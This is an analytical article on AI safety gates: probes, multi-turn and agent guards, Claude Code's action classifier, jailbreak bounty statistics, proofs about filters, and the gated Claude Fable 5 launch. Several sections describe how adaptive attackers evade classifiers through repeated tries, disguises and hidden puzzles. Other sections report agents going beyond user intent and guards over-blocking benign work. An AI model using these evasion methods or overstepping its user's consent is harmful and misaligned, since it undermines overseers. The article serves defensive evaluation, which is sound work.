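The moving-average and MultiMax probes caught nearly all the long attacks but raised many false alarms. A 20-head version of MultiMax flagged 82.1% of long benign prompts, although probes of this kind vary a lot between training runs. Some of these false positives probably occurred because the threshold was set on short prompts. The highest of 900,000 token scores is usually higher than the highest of a few hundred, so that threshold is too low for long prompts.

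The rolling-window probe did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without needing that training. In a separate search, AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. Both designs that the researchers picked from the run also used a maximum. Such designs seem to have an advantage only on inputs whose lengths differ from those in training. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, plain attention probes did as well as any other design.

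Even the rolling-window probe's 1.2% is about twelve times the false positive rate that many operators allow. That probe also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and escalate. The moving-average probe missed few of those attacks but flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations about security. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 benign conversations, in which each one would account for 1.6 percentage points. A short window can still capture some of the history, because the activations at a late token also reflect earlier messages. The probes had 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from, so a lack of examples may have limited them more than their formulas did.

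### A thousand checks in one session

False positives also add up over a long session of short messages. At a rate of 0.05% per check, the formula given earlier puts the chance of at least one false positive in 1,000 independent checks at

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 39%.

To bring that down to 1%, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% per check. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 benign checks with no false positives (3 divided by the rate).

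Correlation between checks lowers the share of sessions with a false positive. If all 1,000 checks in a session always agreed, only 0.05% of sessions would have one. If the checks formed 50 independent groups of 20, and the checks within each group always agreed, 2.5% would. The average stays at half a false positive per session in every case, so with groups of 20 the few affected sessions get about 20 each.

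An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per session from the rate per check, and has to measure whole sessions. The per-task threshold of *DreamGuard* accounts for any correlation and needs far less data to set. By the earlier calculation, 299 safe tasks are enough to support a limit of 1% per task with 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to catching harm, because an attack with ten harmful steps gives a guard ten chances to catch it. If the guard catches 20% of harmful steps and its errors are independent, it catches at least one step in 89% of such attacks. If the steps are so alike that the guard catches either all of them or none, it catches only 20% of the attacks.

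### Scores that carry over from turn to turn

A stateful gate stores information from earlier in a conversation and raises the risk score as evidence builds up. In July 2026, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposed a gate that combines three signals, each between 0 and 1.

- Drift (D) measures how far the conversation has moved from the opening request. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
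- Accumulation (A) tracks what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. A public fact has a weight of 0.05 and a restricted one 0.35. The score also rises with the square of the share of a profile already revealed, so the last few facts count most.
- Compliance (C) rises if the model has refused less often over the last six turns. An unchanged refusal rate gives 0.5.

The combined score is

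0.35 · D + 0.45 · A + 0.20 · C,

and the gate issues a warning at 0.45. If D is 0.4, A is 0.5 and C is 0.7, the score is 0.505, so three moderate signals are enough. If the risk persists, the response escalates through the stages described earlier, up to ending the session.

The researchers first illustrated the score on 30-turn conversations with invented signal values. The harmless conversation stayed below 0.09. When a user split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, the score passed 0.45 by turn 25. When a user gradually wore down the model's refusals, the score never rose above 0.173, so the default threshold would have missed one of the researchers' own example attacks. The scores also don't quite fit the formula, because an unchanged refusal rate alone contributes 0.10, which is more than the harmless conversation's whole score.

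On labelled conversations, the weighted score did little better than chance. The researchers generated 1,200 synthetic sessions of eight user turns, half harmful and half harmless, on matching topics. On the 240 sessions held out for testing, the AUROC was 0.598, and a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions also flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. For harmful sessions in which the user pieced together a private profile, the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Their harmless counterparts discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software detected more names and places in them than in the harmful sessions, which had fictional targets. The refusal signal, a keyword count, was also weak, agreeing with the guard model Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

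The paper's main detector is CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes the three signals and several other features turn by turn. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the same test but fell to 0.829 after a language model rephrased the templates behind the sessions, so it had partly learned their wording. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both versions of the test.

A better test used 750 escalating conversations written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. The equal length matters because in the original collection every escalating conversation had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns gave a perfect AUROC. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic sessions, ranked the new set well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold set on synthetic data, it detected 20.7% of the attacks, with 1.8% false positives. Catching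 90% would have required flagging 16.2% of ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard, which reads the whole transcript, had an AUROC of 0.997 but takes about a second per session, while CRA-Net's own network takes less than a millisecond.

The paper's headline result is harder to accept. At a threshold of 0.492, the CRA-Net variant reportedly detected every harmful session in an expanded synthetic test and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. At 0.476, it reportedly detected 90% and flagged all 1,000. Raising a threshold can't increase detection, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the false positive rates are right, lowering the threshold by 0.016 is enough to go from flagging none of the ordinary chats to flagging all of them.

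### Agent tasks in which each step looks harmless

*DreamGuard* gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each operation is routine, but together they leak confidential data. A guard that reads the whole record faces dilution again, because it has to pick out rare warning signs from long, noisy histories (*TRACE*, 2026). *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a model's internal states to score the whole series of steps.

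*DreamGuard* keeps a fixed-size summary of the task so far and predicts how the next action would change it. From that prediction it estimates the risk that the action itself does harm and the risk that the task is heading toward harm. The training labels for the second risk rise as the harmful step approaches. The guard then combines the immediate risk a with two running averages of the second risk, b and c. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

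1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

Values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.79, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one.

The table compares it with TRACES, which also tracks risk across steps, and with Llama Guard 4, a general guard model. The rates are for whole tasks.

| Test set | DreamGuard: detected, false positives | Llama Guard 4: detected, false positives | TRACES: detected, false positives |
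|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (risk builds up) | 96.3%, 3.7% | 40.7%, 77.8% | 96.3%, 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9%, 29.4% | 67.4%, 6.3% | 35.0%, 20.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2%, 13.6% | 16.3%, 0.0% | 16.2%, 21.8% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2%, 9.8% | 42.7%, 1.2% | 72.8%, 36.1% |

The first row favours *DreamGuard* because its developers trained it and set its thresholds on other tasks from SafetyDrift. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 27 safe and 27 unsafe tasks, and one false positive in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. With the same thresholds, the false positive rate on the other three sets ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%.

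Memory seems to help. Without its running summary, the guard caught every unsafe task in ASSE-Security but also flagged 73.7% of safe ones, and its F1 fell from 82.9 to 74.7. Early warning is less reliable. The full guard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift tasks, but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security tasks.

Guards that check individual actions differ greatly in how cautious they are. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the guard AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but wrongly blocked 73.5% of safe ones. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, used as a guard, caught only 22.2% of unsafe cases and wrongly blocked 1.1% of safe ones. TS-Guard was more balanced, catching 74.7% and wrongly blocking 5.6%. If errors are independent and 5.6% of safe actions are blocked, a harmless ten-action task has a 44% chance of at least one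 wrong block.

StepGuard learns from pairs of tasks that have the same history up to a risky step, after which one continues safely and the other doesn't. Its training data also includes harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that it doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. The developers gave more weight in training to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. Compared with standard training, this weighting raised the share of harmless tasks completed by 5.4 points on AgentDojo, to 90.7%, and by 6.7 points on a similar test, AgentDyn, to 66.7%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by only 0.3 points on each test.

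On AgentHarm, which tests harmful user requests, StepGuard cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%, and no guard that Zheng and colleagues tested did clearly better.

False positives also reduce task completion for robots and other agents with bodies. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 2.68% of harmless instructions when it checked what the agent perceived, but 18.39% when it checked the agent's detailed plan, probably because plans contain action verbs that sound dangerous out of context. The agent completed 59.20% of safe tasks with the perception check, close to the 61.87% it completed without a guard. It completed 45.15% when another guard, EMBGuard, checked the plan with a false positive rate of 26.76%.

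### Blocking an action without ending the task

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate on the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, which reduces the chances for a false positive. A classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands, before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so if the agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier can judge what the script does. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

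The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a session of 1,000 harmless calls would have a 98% chance of at least one wrong block. If each block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Instead, the gate returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

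If errors were independent, about 1 in 16,000 such sessions would have three false positives in a row. The true figure is probably higher, because a blocked agent may well try something similar next. At the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions have at least one block, justified or not, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With independent errors on 0.4% of calls, false positives alone would cause at least one block in about 10% of 26-call sessions.

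The gate missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't approved overwriting the project's shared history. Reading the whole session gives the classifier the evidence it needs to judge consent, but also more chances to misread that evidence.

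People who approve each action by hand can do much worse than the gate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the gate's block rate stayed flat. But each planted command was dangerous by itself, so the study doesn't measure how well people or the gate would catch harm spread over several routine commands.

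## Attackers who search for inputs that score below the threshold

An adaptive attacker sends an input, sees whether the gate stops it and, if so, changes it and tries again. Misses that look rare in a test matter a great deal here, because the attacker needs only one and can keep searching.

### What repeated tries do to a detection rate

The formula for at least one false positive in a session works for attackers too. If each independent try gets past the gate with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

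1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Detection rate per try | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each try has a probability p of evading detection, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of success. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% is a large improvement for the operator, but it only increases the number of messages the attacker needs from about 300 to about 3,000, which software can send overnight.

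Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, gives one set of totals on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that covers 4,508 participants, 26 models and 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. The average participant made some 1,260 attempts, and if each had an independent 2.8% chance, practically anyone who made that many would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, or 26%, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must account for part of the gap. An average success rate therefore overstates the danger from most people and understates the danger from the skilled few.

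*Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, which sells security products, compares single prompts with attacks that continue over several turns. Single prompts succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%, about what the formula gives for 5 and 10 independent tries. The two models had similar single-prompt rates, but the longer attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4. Against three Amazon Nova models, however, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single prompts.

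### What a visible block gives away

The formula assumes blind guessing, and an attacker who can see when an input is blocked can do better. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries. An attacker learns less from a gate than from those clicks, only whether the whole input was blocked. Even so, the attacker can keep the changes that got through and drop the rest, so p rises as the search goes on.

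Honest users need the same information. A developer whose software receives a refusal marker and a category such as "cyber" can explain the block or send the request elsewhere. An operator could hide the trigger by quietly weakening the answer, but then a student with a harmless question gets a worse answer and no explanation. This problem came up with Claude Fable 5. Hiding the trigger also works best against novices, since an expert can often tell that an answer is poor.

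### Old attacks make a gate look stronger

Developers usually test a gate on published jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues measured how misleading that can be. They tested their scorers for cyberattack requests on published jailbreaks and on a new set in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story. Another model checked that the protected model's answers to the rewritten requests were harmful.

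| Scorer | Published jailbreaks missed | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The ranking of the scorers also changed. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers had selected for further work, missed about a quarter as many of the published jailbreaks as Flash did, but twice as many of the new attacks. An operator who compared the two only on the published jailbreaks would have chosen the one that did worse against new attacks.

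The new set, which the researchers call adaptive, is a mild version of what an adaptive attacker can do, because the model that wrote the attacks made one attempt at each and never saw how the probe classified them. An earlier, more elaborate method told the attacking model whether each attempt had succeeded and let it revise. That method did not do significantly better, so feedback does not always help an automated attacker much. Automated attackers also need accurate scoring. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring had counted a missing answer as a success.

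Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite earlier work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible, and suggest adding defences that look at users as well as prompts. Google DeepMind still deployed probes, which makes sense if most misuse comes from people who don't search hard for inputs that evade them.

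### Red-teaming Anthropic's four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best public record of people searching for ways past a gate. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of its safeguard and find weaknesses. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

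Language models graded each answer against a list of the key facts that an undefended model gives. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the undefended model's. The developers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got six or more of the eight answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
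| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The participants also reported how long their attacks took to develop. The four attacks that got all eight answers against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours, and the one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only one in the probe-based system took 30. These figures don't form a trend, because the first two cover only attacks that got all eight answers, while the last two cover all high-risk vulnerabilities.

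The developers point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. But a system with one known vulnerability will usually have a longer minimum than one with 13, even if each vulnerability is equally hard to find. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average.

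The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system, based on activity logs. They averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones or generated by software.

The zero in the cascade's row applies only to the bounty programme, whose participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. More queries are therefore a poor substitute for more skilled attackers, and the zero for the probe-based system may also depend on who tested it.

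### How much the counts can prove

The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 18.7 per million queries to 5.1, which looks like a clear improvement. But the last figure rests on a single discovery. If the probe-based system had been exactly as weak as the separate classifiers, the expected number of discoveries in 198,000 queries would have been

198,000 × 13 / 695,000 = 3.7.

When discoveries are independent and rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding at most one is

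e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) = 12%.

Allowing for the uncertainty in the older rate raises this to about 15%. By the usual 5% standard, one discovery in 198,000 queries is therefore compatible with no improvement. The 95% range for the new rate, about 0.1 to 28 discoveries per million queries, includes the old rate of 18.7. It also includes rates far below the observed 5.1, so the system may be much better than it looks.

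The evidence for the exchange classifier is no stronger. It had two discoveries in 226,000 queries, and if it had been as weak as the separate classifiers, there would still be two or fewer about 25% of the time. The three newer systems can be grouped because they all judge answers along with their prompts, and together they give better evidence of progress. They had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would favour the newer systems this strongly about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the change of design helped, but it is weaker because nobody planned the comparison in advance.

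The four systems also guarded three different Claude models. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with the grading lists, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also paid more for attacks that got answers to all eight questions and less for partial ones, so participants had less reason to submit an attack that got six. Discoveries also aren't independent, because one talented person may find several.

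### Why it helped to judge answers with their prompts

If separate classifiers check the prompt and the answer, an attacker can put the information needed to interpret the answer in the prompt, which the answer classifier doesn't see. An exchange classifier sees both, so instructions that help the protected model decode a disguised request also help the classifier recognise it. The attacker can still exploit any difference in ability between the two models, because the classifier is usually smaller and may fail to follow something that the protected model understands.

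A probe narrows that difference because it reads the protected model's own activations. In its summary of the work, Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output, but the evidence is mixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their probe on an open model blocked none of the prompts that an attack had tuned against it. Users of a commercial model can't see its activations, though, so they can't tune prompts against them as directly.

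### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker has to get past the trigger and still get a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. They ran the attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

The model got 74.2% of the questions right without a disguise, 49% with one of the attacks, and 32.3% with the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The milder attack therefore left about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the harsher one left about 15%.

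The disguise requires the model to work out what the question is and write in an unfamiliar form while it reasons about the science. This probably interferes more with its reasoning when the form is further from ordinary writing and the model must keep track of more. A new disguise might therefore interfere only slightly, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

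This loss acts as a further safeguard. Under the bounty's grading, an attack that gets past every classifier but ruins the answers doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. But the protection could fade as models improve, because a stronger model that loses half of its advantage over guessing may still give better answers than an older model used without any disguise.

### How long experts need

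The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The time it took to find one for biological misuse grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

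In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reported that the underlying times had risen from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours (Davies, 2025). That is a large gain for six months' work, though 7 hours is still less than one expert's working day.

The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the 40-fold rise as an example of better safeguards in general, without mentioning biology. The omission matters because companies have put their strongest safeguards around a few subjects, so the time needed to jailbreak a model on one subject is a poor guide to the time needed on others. Davies also reports that one model took around 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but around 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

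Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment, including separate classifiers that run alongside the model. More capable models were not much safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, since their users can leave out the classifiers.

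The time experts need can also fall suddenly when someone automates the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The times from 2025 therefore show how long experts needed with that year's tools.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how much an attack costs rather than how long it takes. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported tests in which software combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost of finding an attack that was universal in every domain tested was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates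 that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

That figure measures what it takes to recombine known techniques, so it has the same bias as any test that uses old attacks. FAR.AI calls its numbers optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. With expertise, attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

### Certificates for a guard classifier

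Red-teaming can find attacks but can't rule them out, which a proof could do, at least in principle. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues describe their May 2026 paper, *Beyond Red-Teaming*, as the first formal safety analysis of guard classifiers.

Their method examines only the last step of the classifier, which turns a list of activations x into the score σ(w·x + b). The researchers ran 10,000 known harmful texts through each classifier, recorded the activations just before this step, and drew a box around them. If activation i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ inside the box, the lowest possible raw value is

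z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier provably flags every point in the box. Suppose there are two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, and the first ranges from 1 to 3 while the second ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest score is at the point (1, 1), where the raw value is 1 and the score is 0.73. The classifier therefore flags the whole box if τ is 0.5, but misses at least this point if τ is 0.8.

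Kezins and colleagues tried this on three classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. The failures are not very surprising, because some of the 10,000 harmful texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below any threshold the researchers used, and a box that contains even one missed text must fail. A classifier would need to catch every example in a box before the proof could establish anything about the space between them.

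The researchers also fitted bell curves to the harmful activations and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above τ. This gives a probability instead of a guarantee. They used two thresholds, one that balanced false positives against false negatives and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a separate test. The false positive rates below follow from the precision they report on 100 benign texts.

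| Classifier | Balanced threshold: certified share, false positives | Low threshold: certified share, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55%, 6% | 100%, 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90%, 25% | 98%, 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80%, 3% | 80%, 3% |

BERT's 100% certificate comes with a threshold that stops more than half of benign texts. The certified shares are also a poor guide to which classifier is best. Llama had by far the highest AUROC, 0.994 against GPT-2's 0.823, but a lower certified share at the balanced threshold. This is probably in part because its activations were too spread out for the bell curves to fit well.

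A certified share has the same weakness against a search as an average detection rate. It gives the chance that a random draw from known kinds of harm scores above τ, but an attacker does not draw at random. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of toxic language in the sample. It doesn't cover the many layers that turn text into activations, where a disguise takes effect. The researchers also can't turn a weak point in the box back into text, so they can't tell whether any sentence would produce it.

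### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their main theorem covers filters that run significantly faster than the model they guard, as almost all prompt filters do, and whose builders can query the model but not look inside it.

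The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a long series of calculations that using more computers cannot shorten. Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices of wording that any innocent text contains. A model with enough time can recover the request and answer it, but a filter with less time cannot distinguish the text from an innocent one, whatever threshold its operator sets. If the filter lets innocent prompts through, it must also let through nearly all harmful prompts disguised this way.

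The theorem shows only that some model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues build one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots do not normally solve cryptographic puzzles hidden in a user's choice of words. But Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. Attacks that scatter a request through a long document already work in a roughly similar way, because the model pieces the request back together and a quick check of the prompt does not.

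Two extensions cover filters with much more computing power, but they assume the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. A third covers filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them.

Filters that read the answer as well as the prompt have more information. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail, even with more computing time than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself. Their example is a long business plan that subtly shuts out certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are closer to that case, which is one reason for a gate to check answers on such subjects.

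The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model's internals, but a probe reads activations that the model has already computed, including any involved in uncovering a hidden request. The theorem doesn't guarantee that probes succeed, and the results of Kramár and colleagues show that they often fail. It does suggest that a gate with access to the model's internals can avoid a limit that applies to a small, separate guard.

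### Making the search slow and noticeable

Neither the proofs nor the red-teaming results show that a gate can stop every attacker. The usual reply is that a gate doesn't have to be perfect if it makes the search laborious and gives the operator time to notice. FAR.AI describes the attempt as a race in which attackers may give up, find a weak model, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them.

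The search formula shows how much noticing can help. Suppose p is 0.1%. An attacker with 1,000 tries on one account has a 63% chance of success. If the operator closes an account after 20 blocks, the chance per account is

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2%,

and the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. A limit on n therefore does as much here as a large improvement in p, and it works without a better scorer. It fails if accounts are free and anonymous, or if the attacker develops the method on another model and arrives with something that works the first time.

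Frequent blocks identify people who are searching for inputs that get past the classifiers. To count only genuine red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues included accounts on which the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, a hundred times the share they refused on live traffic. But the same rule would catch some honest specialists. Anthropic's first classifiers flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, so a chemist who asks many of them could look like an attacker. A high block rate is therefore a better reason for a person to review an account than for software to close it.

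The time it takes to find an attack protects a system only until someone shares the method. An attacker may spend 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak, but the next person can copy it in a minute. Once the method is shared, the operator has to learn of it and retrain the gate. A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how easily others can reuse each one. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Two attacks that took equally long to find could then receive very different grades.

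## Claude Fable 5: a gated model in public use

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional gates. Those gates drew complaints within hours and a government order within three days.

### What the gates covered at launch

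Anthropic announced gates for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. When a gate was triggered, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this as rerouting higher-risk queries to lower-performing models. A fourth gate, against help with building frontier AI models, appeared in the 319-page technical document released with the model.

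The cybersecurity gate is a cascade like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made up of a probe and a separate classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developers weighted the training data toward long agent tasks because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns, so the stronger model had already done some work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when the gate blocked requests outright. If those tests include ExploitBench, the early turns were probably mostly preparation.

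In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited a bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of that effort targeted a different model, Opus 4.8, in a public contest with about 100,000 attempts. The contest protected Opus 4.8 with a similar classifier and a probe trained for that model, and it produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. In a private contest on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded, which puts the success rate below about 0.15% per submission with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to people who had no API access for automating their attacks and couldn't rewind the conversation after a block.

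The UK's AI Security Institute got further against the launch version of the gate. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious agent task, but not reliably a whole task. Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. Published attacks made the gate look stronger than new ones did, as in Google DeepMind's tests.

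Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind and try again. It completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. A request that Fable 5's gate stops therefore goes to a model that is easier to misuse. The fallback still reduces harm because Opus 4.8 is much less capable. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 wrote code that successfully exploited a flaw in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

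### The safety margin

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity gate should and should not stop. An activity is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders do it.

| Group | Examples | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
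| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of requests that the gate blocks even though they are probably benign. It covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that look harmless, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

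The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a plain request for ransomware scores 0.95 and a disguise lowers any score by 0.4. The disguised request scores 0.55, so it gets past a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.3. The same disguise would still get a request to scan a public system past the 0.3 threshold by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.2, but that request is not very dangerous. Anthropic classifies all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

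This argument holds only if disguises lower scores modestly, but some lower them far more. On one model, the machine-tuned endings that Tehabsim and colleagues tested hid almost every harmful request from a detector, and no practical margin would have been large enough to compensate.

Much of the disruption caused by the safety margin falls on security professionals. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable 5 redirected his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

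At first, Anthropic made little attempt to separate harmful biology and chemistry requests from benign ones, and sent most requests on these subjects to Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, including people who never ask about biology.

### How often the gates acted

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected higher rates found by independent testers.

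| Tester or test | What it counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

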